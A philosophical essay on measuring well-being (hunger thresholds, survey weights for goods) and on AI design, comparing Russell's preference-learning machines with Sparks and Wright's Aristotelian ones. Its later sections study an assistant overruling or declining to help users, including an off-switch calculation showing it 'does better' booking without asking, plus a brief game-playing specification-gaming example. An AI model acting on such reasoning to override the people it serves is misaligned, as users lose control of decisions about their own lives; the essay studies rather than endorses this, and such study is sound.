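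Choosing can itself be part of a good life. Sen suggests that if two people achieve the same things but only one of them had real alternatives, that person may be better off. Basu and López-Calva give the example of someone who stays in Poland instead of going to Florida. To judge that person's quality of life, we need to know whether they could have gone or lacked the money or the visa. If Sen is right, a worker who chooses to take a class gets something that a worker sent by their manager does not, even if both learn the same amount. An observer therefore has to know what the person could have done as well as what they did.

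### The overtime and the class in numbers

Suppose an observer recognises three goods: knowledge, company and financial security. The observer scores what each evening adds to them on a common scale, then adds up the scores, giving each good equal weight. The class adds 4 to knowledge and 3 to company. The overtime adds 9 to security if the worker is in debt, because the pay prevents a missed payment and the charges that follow, but only 2 if the worker has no debts.

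| | Class | Overtime, in debt | Overtime, no debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Company | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 9 | 2 |

The overtime is better by 2 for the worker in debt, and the class is better by 5 for the worker without debts. If both take the overtime, they make the same choice from the same options, and may have the same preferences, but the choice is prudent for the worker in debt and imprudent for the other.

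Suppose the observer sees a worker take the overtime once and doesn't know about the worker's finances. The worker may be in debt and choosing well. Or the worker may have no debts but be someone for whom security matters much more than the other two goods. If security has 4 times the weight of each of the others, the overtime scores 8 and the class 7, and the overtime scores higher whenever security has more than 3.5 times their weight. Or the worker may have no debts, the three goods may matter equally, and the overtime may be a mistake, scoring 5 less than the class. The observer sees the same choice in all three cases, so can't use it to distinguish between different circumstances, different weights and error.

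The worker's bank statement would help. If it shows no debts, the observer can rule out circumstances as the explanation, but still has to decide between unusual weights and a mistake. If it shows large debts, the choice looks prudent, although it would still be a mistake if security has less than seven-ninths the weight of each other good for that worker. Watching the worker for longer would also help a little. A worker who switches to the class a month after paying off a loan was probably responding to the debt. One who was never in debt and takes every shift may care a great deal about security or just be in the habit of saying yes.

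The scores could also be wrong. The class may add only 1 to knowledge if the worker already knows most of the subject, and the overtime may add to company if the worker's closest friends are on the same shift. Adding the scores assumes that each good contributes independently of the others, which is false if learning is worth more when there is someone to discuss it with. The observer has to be more accurate when the options are closer. For the worker without debts, the class would still have the higher total if its scores were half as large, but for the worker in debt, an error of slightly more than 2 would reverse the ranking.

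An observer who only wants to know what the worker prefers can leave the table blank. The logit model described earlier ranked the two evenings by how often the worker chose each, without using any information about what either evening did for the worker.

### Inferring hunger from diet

Nourishment is a good test of whether contributions can be estimated in practice, because almost everyone agrees that it matters and scientists know a lot about what food does. Governments often count people as undernourished if they eat fewer calories than a fixed norm. But as the clerk and the builder illustrate, people's needs vary with age, sex, health and physical activity. Needs also depend on how much of their food people absorb, which is less if they often have diarrhoea. Experts disagree about what the right norm is and whether there is one.

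On average, people in rural India ate about 10 per cent fewer calories in 2004–05 than in 1983, although incomes had risen. The economists Angus Deaton and Jean Drèze suggested that people needed less food because they were healthier and did less physical work. Kaicker and Gaiha (2011), in *Calorie Thresholds and Undernutrition in India, 1993–2004*, call this explanation largely conjectural. Without knowing how people's needs had changed, nobody could tell from the fall in calories whether they were becoming worse nourished.

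The economists Robert Jensen and Nolan Miller proposed inferring need from people's choices of food. Very hungry people get headaches and feel dizzy, so they can be expected to spend their money on the cheapest source of calories, usually a staple such as rice or wheat. Once they have enough to subsist on, extra calories matter less to them, and they start to buy meat, fruit and other foods they enjoy more. The share of their calories that comes from the staple should therefore begin to fall at about the point where they stop being hungry. The share at that point is the threshold, and anyone above it counts as undernourished. If the threshold is 80 per cent, a builder who eats 2,500 calories a day and gets 90 per cent of them from rice counts as undernourished, while a clerk who eats 1,900 and gets 60 per cent from rice does not. A fixed norm of 2,100 calories a day would instead classify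 the clerk as undernourished and the builder as adequately fed.

In Jensen and Miller's model, people choose a quantity q₁ of the staple and q₂ of a tastier food so as to maximise

u(q₁, q₂) − h(k₁q₁ + k₂q₂ − s),

within their budget. Here u is the ordinary utility of the two foods, k₁ and k₂ are the calories in a unit of each, and s is the number of calories the person needs for subsistence. The term in the second brackets is the person's surplus over that need, and h is a penalty for hunger. When the surplus is well below zero, the penalty falls so steeply with each extra calorie that people behave almost as if they wanted only calories. When it is well above zero, the penalty hardly changes, and people choose by taste. The observer never has to measure s, because the person's behaviour changes when they reach it.

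This method gets around the problem of conversion, since people can feel hunger that an observer cannot measure. Jensen and Miller found that the threshold in their Chinese data hardly varied with age, height, weight or activity. But the method works only if, apart from the effect of hunger, people prefer the same mix of foods as they get richer. If people want more variety when they have more money, the staple's share will fall even among those who were never hungry. Kaicker and Gaiha add that the same pattern would appear if people put staples ahead of all other foods up to some amount, for whatever reason. The method also leaves out nutrients other than calories, does not measure how severe someone's hunger is, and does not account for bodies that have adjusted to long deprivation.

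Kaicker and Gaiha tried the method on Indian household surveys, using cereals as the staple. They first related the cereal share to household spending alone, as Jensen and Miller had done. They then added food prices, household size, the proportion of adult men, caste and state. Their estimates for rural India differ greatly:

| Measure of undernourishment | 1993 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,400 calories a day | 71% | 80% |
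| Under 1,800 calories a day | 31% | 37% |
| Cereal share, spending only | 27% | 16% |
| Cereal share, with prices and household characteristics | 10% | 9% |

Undernourishment rose when measured by either calorie norm, fell sharply when measured by the simple version of Jensen and Miller's method, and barely changed when measured by the fuller version. Kaicker and Gaiha particularly fault the simple version for ignoring food prices. When vegetables become more expensive, for example, even very poor households eat relatively more cereal, and so look hungrier. But among the poorest rural households in 1993, a 10 per cent rise in vegetable prices raised the cereal share by only about 0.2 per cent, so prices alone are unlikely to explain why the estimate for that year fell from 27 to 10 per cent. Kaicker and Gaiha had also changed their statistical technique and split households into four groups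 by spending, and in some of those groups the effect of spending was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Their results are better evidence that the estimates depend heavily on the model than that the true figure was 10 per cent.

They also object that the method treats people alike even when their spending differs greatly. Almost 25 of the 27 percentage points in 1993 came from households that spent more than the level at which the cereal share typically starts to fall. Some of these people may have needed more food because they did heavy work, which is what the method is supposed to detect, but others may have liked rice. We can't tell which from diet alone, just as we can't tell from one evening's overtime whether a worker is in debt or cares unusually much about security.

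### Subsidised food in China

Jensen and Miller also tested directly whether subsidising staple foods improves poor people's nutrition, as many governments expect when they make rice or wheat cheaper. *Do Consumer Price Subsidies Really Improve Nutrition?* (2011) reports a randomised trial of such subsidies. The trial covered 3,661 people in the Chinese provinces of Hunan and Gansu in 2006 and 2007, according to J-PAL's *Consumer Price Subsidies and Nutrition in China*. Jensen and Miller found no evidence that the subsidies improved nutrition, and the subsidies may have made it worse for some households.

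A subsidy on something people already buy a lot of also makes them richer, and they may spend the gain on food that tastes better but provides fewer calories for the money. Suppose a kilo of rice costs 2 yuan and contains 3,500 calories, while a kilo of pork costs 10 yuan and contains 4,000. A family with 10 yuan a day buys 3 kilos of rice and 0.4 kilos of pork, which comes to 12,100 calories. If a subsidy cuts the price of rice to 1.5 yuan a kilo, the family could buy the same food for 8.5 yuan and spend the rest on more rice. If it buys 2.6 kilos of rice and 0.61 kilos of pork instead, it still spends 10 yuan but gets only 11,540 calories.

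By the standard of revealed preference, the family is better off, because it could have bought its old diet and chose something else. Whether the new diet is better for it is harder to say. If the family was already eating enough, it has lost nothing important and enjoys its meals more. If it was not, it has given up nourishment for taste, and an observer would have to know how much each matters. The staple share favours the first interpretation. The family used to get 87 per cent of its calories from rice and now gets 79 per cent, so with a threshold of 80 per cent it would stop counting as hungry even as its calories fell. But the price of rice has also changed, so the old threshold may no longer apply. Measuring the family's weight and health would be a better check than recording more of its purchases.

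The effect of extra money on nutrition also varies from place to place. *Nutrient adequacy for poor households in Africa would improve with higher income* reports that among very poor Africans, higher spending is closely associated with higher intake of calories and of micronutrients such as vitamins. In countries that depend on one main staple, such as Malawi and Niger, what people eat also depends heavily on the price of that staple. These findings come from household data and simulations, so they are weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial would be. They are still a good reason not to assume that cheaper maize would do as little for a hungry family in Malawi as the subsidies did in Hunan and Gansu.

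## Can choices show which goods matter and how much?

To compare the overtime with the evening class, the observer also had to decide which goods to count and how much weight to give each. Philosophers have mostly drawn up lists of goods by reflection. Some economists have tried to infer the weights from people's choices.

### Lists drawn up by reflection

In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He thinks that anyone who understands these goods can see that they are worth pursuing, and that nobody can derive this from anything more basic. He does defend knowledge against sceptics, on the grounds that someone who argues seriously that knowledge is not worth having presumably thinks this conclusion is worth knowing. The sceptic is then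 being inconsistent, but the argument has no obvious counterpart for play or friendship.

James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) lists accomplishment, autonomy and liberty, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relationships as goods. Griffin starts from informed desire, but he doubts that we can cleanly separate wanting something from seeing that it is worth having. Nussbaum asks what a person must be able to do and be to live with human dignity. She tests her ten capabilities against people's considered judgements in different cultures, and hopes that people with different religions and philosophies can accept them as a basis for politics. She uses informed desire only as a supporting check.

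The usual objection is that such lists are arbitrary. Religion is on Finnis's list but not Griffin's, enjoyment is on Griffin's but not Finnis's, and Nussbaum's includes living in relation to animals and plants. One reply is that explanations run out at some point in every theory of well-being. A hedonist's list has one item, pleasure, and hedonists can't say much about why it belongs there. Perfectionists do offer an explanation by appealing to human nature, but they then have to say which parts of human nature matter. Defenders can also point out that all three lists include knowledge or understanding, close relationships and some control over one's own life. This agreement is some evidence for those items, but it is weaker because all three philosophers had read Aristotle and so did not reach their lists independently.

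None of these lists comes with weights. Finnis denies that anyone can measure the basic goods on a common scale, and Nussbaum denies that more of one capability can make up for having too little of another. Sen prefers to leave both the list and the weights to public discussion.

### Choosing against one's own happiness

Weights would be unnecessary if people sought only one thing, such as happiness. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012) with 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, students at Cornell University and a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. In one of 13 scenarios, one job pays $80,000 a year and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and another pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows 6. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life.

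The option people said they would choose matched the one they thought would make them happier 83 per cent of the time across the scenarios. When the two answers differed, they usually differed in the same direction. In Denver, 12 per cent of people said they would choose the higher pay even though they thought more sleep would make them happier, and only 1 per cent said the reverse. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Only 7 per cent of the students said that any of their mismatches were mistakes, although 23 per cent thought they would regret them.

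The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life, and Benjamin and colleagues used these comparisons to estimate how much each aspect affected their choices. When a student's rating of an option for their own happiness rose by one point on a seven-point scale, their inclination to choose it rose by 0.46 points on a six-point scale. The corresponding figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 for control over one's life, 0.08 for the family's happiness, 0.06 for social status and zero for health. The students may still have valued health, because the calculation holds happiness constant and so leaves out whatever health contributes by making people happier. The figure for health also depends on the choice, and was 0.18 when the students decided between socialising and sleep.

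Predicted happiness explained the bigger decisions less well. In a choice between following one's interests and a more practical career, it explained 24 per cent of the variation in the students' choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37 per cent. Of the students who expected a difference in happiness, 35 per cent thought following their interests would make them happier but would choose the practical career. A hedonist could reply that these students would be choosing the worse life. The study is good evidence that people want more than happiness, but it does not show whether anything else is good for them.

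### Weights from trade-offs

The team then tried to estimate weights for as many goods as possible. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, which appeared in its final form in 2014, compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology, economics, existing surveys and their own discussions. Nussbaum's and Sen's books were among their sources. For small changes, they assume that the change in a person's well-being is roughly

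Δu ≈ Σ mⱼ Δwⱼ,

where Δwⱼ is the change in aspect j and mⱼ is its weight, meaning the value of a little more of that aspect to someone who already has a certain amount.

The weights were estimated from the answers of 4,608 Americans to an online survey. Each person saw 30 pairs of options for the next four years, and the options in each pair differed in two to six randomly chosen aspects. For example, one option might be "somewhat higher" on health and the other "somewhat higher" on financial security, with everything else equal. A weight of 0.46 means that moving an aspect from much higher in one option to much higher in the other shifted people's answers by 46 per cent of the response scale.

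In the personal choices, "the overall well-being of you and your family" got the largest weight. The family's happiness came next (0.43), followed by the person's own health (0.42), being a good person who lives by their values (0.40), the quality of family relationships (0.37) and financial security (0.34). Satisfaction with life got 0.31. Social status, power over other people and having a high income compared with others got weights near or below zero.

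Men and women gave very similar weights, as did richer and poorer people. When respondents voted on national policies instead of choosing for themselves, freedom from corruption and abuse of power got the largest weight. Political differences were also larger, with the condition of animals, nature and the environment ranking first among liberals and 113th among conservatives.

Some of the aspects overlap. A person's health is presumably part of "the overall well-being of you and your family", so adding up everything on the list would count it twice. Benjamin and colleagues suggest a test for this. Two aspects probably overlap if people value an increase in both together less than the sum of the values they place on each increase separately.

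The survey also let each person decide what "somewhat higher" meant. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) used numbers instead. People rated their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100 and then chose between changes of 1 to 8 points. Suppose someone rates both their health and their excitement at 60. If they would choose 2 more points of health over 6 more points of excitement, a point of health is worth more than 3 points of excitement to them. If they would choose 7 more points of excitement over the 2 points of health, a point of health is worth less than 3.5 points of excitement. Enough of these choices determine the ratio, apart from errors.

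The main estimates come from 574,282 choices by 896 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A point of "your children's health", estimated only from parents' answers, was worth 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect, while a point of satisfaction with life was worth only about twice as much as the average. In a revised summary, Benjamin and colleagues conclude that people value family, money and health most.

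A point of one aspect may not be comparable in size to a point of another. Benjamin and colleagues therefore also measured each aspect by how much it varies between people, which hardly changed the ranking. They also found that, for many aspects, people who had less of an aspect gave more weight to a further point of it. The weight of a good can therefore depend on how much of it a person already has, so a weight estimated from people with savings may be wrong for a worker in debt.

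### Picking the best and the worst

Health economists use best-worst scaling to weight the answers to ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that measures what adults are able to do and be. It covers five capabilities: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Its designers chose these after interviewing members of the British public, and described four levels of each. To find the weights, researchers show people an imaginary life described by one level of each capability, and ask which of these five levels is the best thing about that life and which is the worst.

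A smaller, invented version has three goods, each at two levels, "a lot" and "a little". One profile might have a lot of friendship, a little security and a lot of enjoyment. Someone might pick the friendship as the best thing in it and the security as the worst. There are eight possible profiles, and each item, such as "a lot of friendship", appears in four of them. If 100 people judge all eight profiles, each item comes up 400 times, and the totals might be as follows.

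| Item | Best | Worst | (Best − worst) / 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of friendship | 280 | 40 | 0.60 |
| A little friendship | 40 | 280 | −0.60 |
| A lot of security | 220 | 40 | 0.45 |
| A little security | 50 | 210 | −0.40 |
| A lot of enjoyment | 160 | 60 | 0.25 |
| A little enjoyment | 50 | 170 | −0.30 |

The weight of a good depends on how much its score rises between the two levels. Friendship rises by 1.20, security by 0.85 and enjoyment by 0.55, for a total of 2.60. Dividing each rise by 2.60 gives weights of 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21. A life with a lot of everything scores 1, a life with a little of everything scores 0, and a life with a lot of friendship and a little of everything else scores 0.46. Researchers usually fit a version of the logit formula instead of counting, but the two methods tend to give similar results when every item appears equally often.

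These weights apply only to the levels in the profiles. If "a little security" became "no security", people would probably pick it as worst more often, and the weight of security would rise.

Terry Flynn and colleagues used this method with 413 people in the United Kingdom to produce the weights for ICECAP-A, published in 2015. Attachment and stability each got about 22 per cent of the total, and autonomy, achievement and enjoyment about 18 per cent each. Some of the instrument's developers call these numbers values, not preferences, because respondents don't have to say what they would give up. That does distinguish the method from trade-off surveys, but people who pick friendship as the best thing about a life are still reporting their own view of what matters, and the method doesn't test whether they are right.

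### Is this still an objective list?

If people's choices set the weights, it is hard to see how the result is objective. Friendship, for example, would count for nothing once people stopped wanting it, which is what a desire theorist would say. Benjamin and colleagues would accept much of this. They call their approach "super-liberal" because it weights aspects only by respondents' preferences, which they think is better than relying on experts' opinions.

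ICECAP-A is harder to defend, because it applies the public's average weights to everybody. Suppose security has at most about 1.2 times the weight of any other good, as stability does in ICECAP-A. On the scores used earlier, the class is then clearly better for the worker without debts, even if that worker cares about security far more than most people do. A desire theorist would object that the weights reflect other people's desires, and an objective list theorist would ask why the average opinion of 413 people should decide what is good for this worker.

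A possible reply is that choices can be evidence of how much a good matters without making it matter. In 1906, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a livestock show in Plymouth. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. The guesses were evidence of the ox's weight but did not determine it. Similarly, an objective list theorist could treat the survey weights as estimates that might be wrong. The two interpretations have different implications if people's choices change for a bad reason. If an advertising campaign persuaded everyone that friendship was a waste of time, friendship's weight in the surveys would fall. Someone who thinks that wanting a thing makes it good would have to say that friendship now matters less for people, unless they could show that the new desires were uninformed. Someone who treats choices as evidence could say instead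 that the surveys had become worse evidence.

This reply answers the charge of circularity, but it demands that the people choosing know what the goods are like, as Mill required of his competent judges. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to trade happiness against physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people were more likely to choose healthy ones. Each group may have understood the value of what it had, or people may just favour what they are used to. Either way, the weights that a survey gives to different goods depend partly on who takes it.

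People must also be judging what is good for themselves. In a footnote, Benjamin and colleagues say that they measure preference, which they expect to differ little from well-being in surveys like theirs. Their largest weight, on children's health, is a reason to doubt this. A sick child does make a parent's life worse, but a weight 67 times the average looks more like a measure of how much parents love their children. A parent who would give up almost anything for a child's health is probably not thinking about their own benefit, so the evidential account would exclude this answer.

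Averaging removes errors only if they point in different directions. Galton's visitors guessed too high about as often as too low, but people answering a survey may all favour answers that sound respectable. Benjamin and colleagues asked respondents whether someone might play down wanting each aspect to avoid looking bad, and found that the answers accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in the weights. The low weight of status in the earlier study may have a similar cause, since other research suggests that people care about status a good deal. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents reported the preferences they would like to have. This is a fault if the aim is to predict behaviour, but it could be an advantage in finding out what is good for people, if those preferences come from reflection and not from a wish to look good.

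Finally, choices can help estimate how much a good matters only if it has a correct weight. If Finnis is right that the basic goods have no common measure, a survey that makes people choose between them will still produce numbers, but those numbers won't be estimates of anything. The 2014 survey had no option for indifference. The 2025 survey let people tick a box to say that a decision did not make sense, which at least gave them a way to refuse.

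Nobody can check the answers against the true weight of friendship, as Galton could check guesses of an ox's weight against its actual weight. Hausman's platitudes would rule out some weights, such as any that made missing a concert worse than going blind, but many would remain, including some that favour the class and some that favour the overtime.

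## How would a machine built to learn people's good differ from one built to learn their preferences?

An economist can leave open whether friendship matters more than security, but an AI assistant that manages the worker's calendar has to decide what to do about the next shift. It could book the overtime, suggest the class, or ask the worker. The right design depends partly on what people's behaviour is evidence of. Stuart Russell thinks machines should use it to learn what people prefer, while Sparks and Wright think machines should also use it to learn what is good for people.

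### Russell's proposal

Designers have usually given a machine a fixed objective and left it to find the best means. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell objects that nobody can state an objective completely. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, but didn't exclude his food. Russell proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from people's behaviour, for example by inverse reinforcement learning.

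When critics heard that Russell wanted to put values into machines, they asked whose values, and what gave well-off Western scientists the right to choose them. *Human-Compatible AI*, by Gardels, quotes Russell's answer that he meant "value" in the technical sense of utility, or how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He prefers the word "preferences" because it does not suggest a moral code. He thinks installing values in machines would be a mistake, because getting them exactly right is so difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He would instead have a machine learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating its predictions as uncertain and incomplete. It could keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth.

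Russell's machine would do much more than copy what people do. A worker who takes every shift might still prefer a life with fewer of them, and the machine could in principle work that out. But it would never see anyone choose between two whole lives, so it would have to infer such preferences from much smaller choices.

The machine's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask. In Russell and his colleagues' off-switch game, a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose an assistant puts the chance that a worker wants a shift at 60 per cent, and booking it is worth 10 if the worker wants it and −10 if not. Booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant asks and the worker always answers correctly, it books only when the worker wants the shift, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. An assistant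 that was certain what the worker wanted would gain nothing by asking.

Gardels objected that people do not share one conception of the good life. Russell replied that a machine that maximised the sum of everyone's utility would respect this variety, because an action that affected only Americans would reflect American preferences, and likewise for Chinese people. Where preferences conflict, somebody has to make trade-offs, with or without a machine. He added that your right to life always outweighs another person's religious belief that requires killing you.

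That last remark doesn't follow from adding up preferences, since the preferences of enough believers could outweigh those of one victim. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, makes the same objection with an example from ancient Rome. If enough spectators enjoy watching lions eat a few Christians, the total may favour letting it happen. Russell clearly does not want this result, but to avoid it he needs a moral claim about rights as well as a model of what each person prefers.

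### Gabriel's six goals

Gabriel distinguishes six goals that designers could give an AI system, and Russell's proposal is closest to the third and fourth. The system could act on:

- a person's **instructions**, taken literally
- the **intentions** behind those instructions
- the preferences that the person's **behaviour** reveals
- the preferences the person would have if **rational and informed**
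- the person's **interests or well-being**, objectively speaking
- **values**, meaning what the system morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

A machine that follows instructions literally can produce results people didn't intend, as Midas's wish did. One trained to maximise its score in the computer game *CoastRunners* went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A machine that acted on people's intentions would avoid this, but people can intend to do harmful things. A machine could instead aim at what people would prefer if they were informed, but its designers would then have to decide how to correct the preferences they observe, and could no longer rely on observation alone. Even a person with all the facts may want to harm themselves.

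Gabriel argues for well-being as the goal because a machine that pursued it would not help people harm themselves and would be less likely to harm one person for the sake of another. Researchers can also collect evidence about what makes lives go well. He therefore suggests, as a rough limit, that acceptable AI should not act against human interests.

His objections to making well-being the only goal mostly concern other people. Stealing may be in someone's interest, and framing an innocent person may be in a society's, but both are usually wrong. The goal also leaves open how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and whether animals and future generations count. He favours moral principles that can combine several goals, such as John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they wish unless they harm others. These objections have little force when an assistant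 is helping one worker choose between two harmless evenings, so preferences and well-being are both still serious candidates for the assistant's goal in that case.

### Ebenezer and the choice of ends

Sparks and Wright accept Russell's idea that machines should learn people's objectives instead of receiving fixed ones. They object to the account of human reasoning he takes from economics, in which people are rational if their preferences are stable and coherent and they choose suitable means to their ends. The account they take from Aristotle also requires that those ends be worth pursuing. They argue that designers should respect some features of human agency that the economic account risks leaving out, though they don't claim that the Aristotelian account is better overall, and they allow for hybrids. They illustrate these features with four characters.

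Ebenezer gives up everything else for money, and his choices are perfectly consistent. A machine built on the economic model would check carefully that he wasn't mistaken about what he wanted and, if it found no mistake, help him get richer. The Aristotelian machine would infer that his true objective is only the right amount of money, and would hinder his pursuit of more, or at least not help with it.

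Sparks and Wright acknowledge that it is odd to attribute to Ebenezer an objective he plainly rejects. They respond by distinguishing between interpreting a person's objectives and helping the person achieve them. Perhaps Ebenezer should have complete authority over how a machine interprets his objectives, but they think it unreasonable to give him the same authority over how it assists him. Russell also rejects "loyal" machines that would help their owners harm others. Sparks and Wright go further, because whole societies can prefer bad ends. Slavery, for example, would be wrong even if everyone, including the slaves, thought it permissible.

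This distinction is useful, but it weakens the case for interpreting Ebenezer in the Aristotelian way. A machine could correctly conclude that he wants as much money as possible, then decline to help because more money would be bad for him. It would need a view of what is good for him only to decide whether to help. A machine that assumed everyone aims at their own good would misread people who don't. It might tell Ebenezer that it was doing what he really wanted when it was doing the opposite.

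Sparks and Wright have a better argument for using ideas about what is good to interpret people's aims. When someone's aims are vague, data about their past choices can't reveal details they have never settled. If the worker asks an assistant for help "getting on in life", the assistant needs some idea of what getting on might mean before it can suggest anything. Even so, it could offer several interpretations and let the worker choose.

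### Sherlock and the frightened patient

Suppose Sherlock uses a drug although he judges that he shouldn't. No overwhelming desire compels him, and he knows that the drug keeps him from achieving his other aims. The economic machine has to work out his true preference. It might take his words as evidence of it and help him quit, or take his behaviour as evidence and help him come to terms with using. The Aristotelian machine would treat his judgement as the evidence of his objective and his drug use as *akrasia*, or weakness of will. It would help him act on his judgement.

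One way to repair the economic model is to give Sherlock preferences about his preferences. He wants the drug, but he also wants not to want it. Sparks and Wright reply that the model only requires him to be consistent, and changing either preference would make him so. The machine could equally help him stop wanting the drug or stop minding that he takes it.

This is a fair criticism of a machine that knows only what Sherlock does and says. But the machine's model of error could include addiction, which Bernheim also treats as a special case. The machine could then conclude that Sherlock prefers to quit, without any theory of the good. Relying on people's judgement also has risks. Someone brought up to think dancing is sinful may judge that they ought to stop, and the Aristotelian machine would help them stop unless it had an independent reason to think dancing harmless.

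Wright's *Humanity Compatible* (2023) draws a different lesson from a similar case, in which a patient declines treatment out of fear of the pain, despite knowing that treatment would be better overall. A machine that satisfied preferences might assume that the patient "really" wanted the treatment and force or manipulate them into having it. If the patient strongly preferred not to be manipulated, the machine would at best treat them like a child who won't take medicine.

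Wright's alternative draws on Immanuel Kant's view that people can act out of respect for moral law as well as from inclination. A Kantian machine would interpret behaviour as an effort to choose autonomously in this sense. It would infer that the patient has chosen their own happiness as an end and needs the treatment to promote it, but not that the patient has chosen the treatment. It would respect the refusal first, and only then help with the fear. Wright worries that machines built on Russell's model would not distinguish human agency from that of other animals, and might turn us into "happy animals".

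A less crude version of Russell's machine could learn that patients care about making their own decisions and give this a lot of weight. But on Wright's view, the patient's choice would then matter only as a means to the patient's overall good, so a large enough medical benefit could outweigh it. The Kantian machine treats the refusal as a limit on what it may do, whatever it has inferred about the patient's preferences or welfare. This protects the patient well, but it doesn't much help an assistant decide which of two evenings to recommend to a worker who has refused neither.

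The two philosophers have since developed these alternatives together. Their *Models of rational agency in human-centered AI* (2025, listed on PhilPeople) considers realist and constructivist alternatives to the economic model. In general, realists hold that some ends are worth pursuing whatever anyone thinks of them, while constructivists hold that what is worth pursuing depends on what rational agents would have to accept.

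### Carnegie and Emma

Carnegie makes large gifts to charity because he believes he should, but it pains him to part with the money. Aristotle would call him merely continent, meaning that he judges and acts correctly without the right feelings. A machine that looked only at Carnegie's choices could not distinguish him from a cheerful donor, and would help him give. The Aristotelian machine would try to help him enjoy giving. An economic machine might instead count his pain as a preference against giving, and his judgement as a preference about that preference. But Sparks and Wright point out that this machine could then resolve the conflict by helping him feel comfortable about keeping his money.

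Russell's proposal can do better than this if the machine compares whole lives, because a life of glad giving differs from a life of painful giving, and Carnegie would probably prefer the first. A record of his donations is still not enough, because the machine also needs evidence of how giving feels to him, such as what he says about it. The case also relies on Aristotle's view that being virtuous is part of living well. On a theory that separates what is morally good from what is good for the giver, giving less might be better for Carnegie himself.

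Emma spends her time daydreaming about parties and love affairs. She thinks of herself as a good person but seldom considers what that involves, so she may give money to someone in need one day and refuse someone in the same position the next. Both machines would help her reflect on her reasons. The economic machine would do this because it assumes that she has stable preferences but doesn't know what they are. The Aristotelian machine would attribute her inconsistency to a poor education, so it would also teach her which ends are good and help her form habits such as temperance.

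If Emma began to behave consistently without thinking about why, the economic machine would have no reason to continue, but the Aristotelian one would, because acting well includes acting for the right reasons. Both diagnoses could be wrong. The logit model would represent Emma's inconsistency as a large random element around a stable set of values, but she may have no such set. As Thoma argued about Joe and the cake, a person's desires can be too vague to rank the options. If Emma's are, reflection would create her preferences, and which questions the machine asked would affect what she ended up wanting.

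### Who stays in control

A machine that corrects Ebenezer's ends, Sherlock's weakness and Carnegie's feelings seems to replace their judgement with its own. Sparks and Wright first consider replying that this doesn't matter, because a machine that really understood the human good better than people do would force them to do only what they would accept if they were fully rational. They prefer to reply that people have privileged access to the human good, because only humans can have feelings such as compassion, which are part of virtue and the main evidence about it. A machine trying to learn what is good could therefore never just ignore what a person does or believes.

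An Aristotelian machine would copy a few models of virtue chosen by its programmers, rather than learn from everyone. It would not have to work out how anything contributes to a good life, but its programmers might choose the wrong models. A machine that learned from everyone would be less exposed to its programmers' mistakes.

The reply shows that a machine would need people as a source of evidence, at least if human feelings are as important to virtue as Aristotle thought, but not that each person would control their own assistant. A machine could consult a million compassionate people and then overrule Ebenezer. Sparks and Wright say it should not treat the behaviour or beliefs of obviously vicious, weak-willed or capricious people as signs of what is good for them. The people the machine is most likely to overrule are therefore those with the least privileged access.

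The off-switch game makes the difference between the two machines more precise. Suppose that 10 and −10 now measure how good or bad the shift would be for the worker, and that the worker judges this correctly with probability q. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4.

Asking is worth more than booking at once, which the assistant expects to be worth 2, only if q is above 0.6. Asking is worth 5 if the worker is right 90 per cent of the time, but only 1.5 if the worker is right 55 per cent of the time. In the second case, the assistant does better by its own standard if it books the shift without asking. The same formula applies to a machine that learns preferences, since people can be wrong about what they want. But people are usually better judges of what they want than of what is good for them, so a machine that aimed at their good would have reason to overrule them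 more often.

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) argue that Russell should have gone further and built machines that assess for themselves which ends are good. They add that this would explain why machines should be uncertain about human ends, and what kind of uncertainty they need. But the calculation suggests that a machine uncertain about the good has a reason to consult people only to the extent that their answers are reliable evidence of it. Designers could forbid the assistant to book anything without permission, but then the worker would stay in control because of the prohibition rather than the assistant's uncertainty.

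### Paternalism and disagreement

Even a machine that was right about what is good for Ebenezer might not be justified in acting on it. Sparks and Wright give two versions of this objection. The first is that people have a right to decide what is good for them, even when they decide badly, as long as they harm nobody else. On this view, only Sherlock's actual consent could justify coercing him, not the consent he would have given if he were rational.

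But refusing to help someone is different from coercing them. If an assistant declines to find Ebenezer more ways to earn money, he can still earn it, just as he could if a friend declined. The objection becomes stronger as people rely more on a few AI systems, because if they all refused, that could amount to a prohibition. Sherlock could actually consent in advance, for example by asking his assistant to block his dealer's number. The assistant would then be enforcing his own decision, although it would still need a rule for what to do when he changed his mind.

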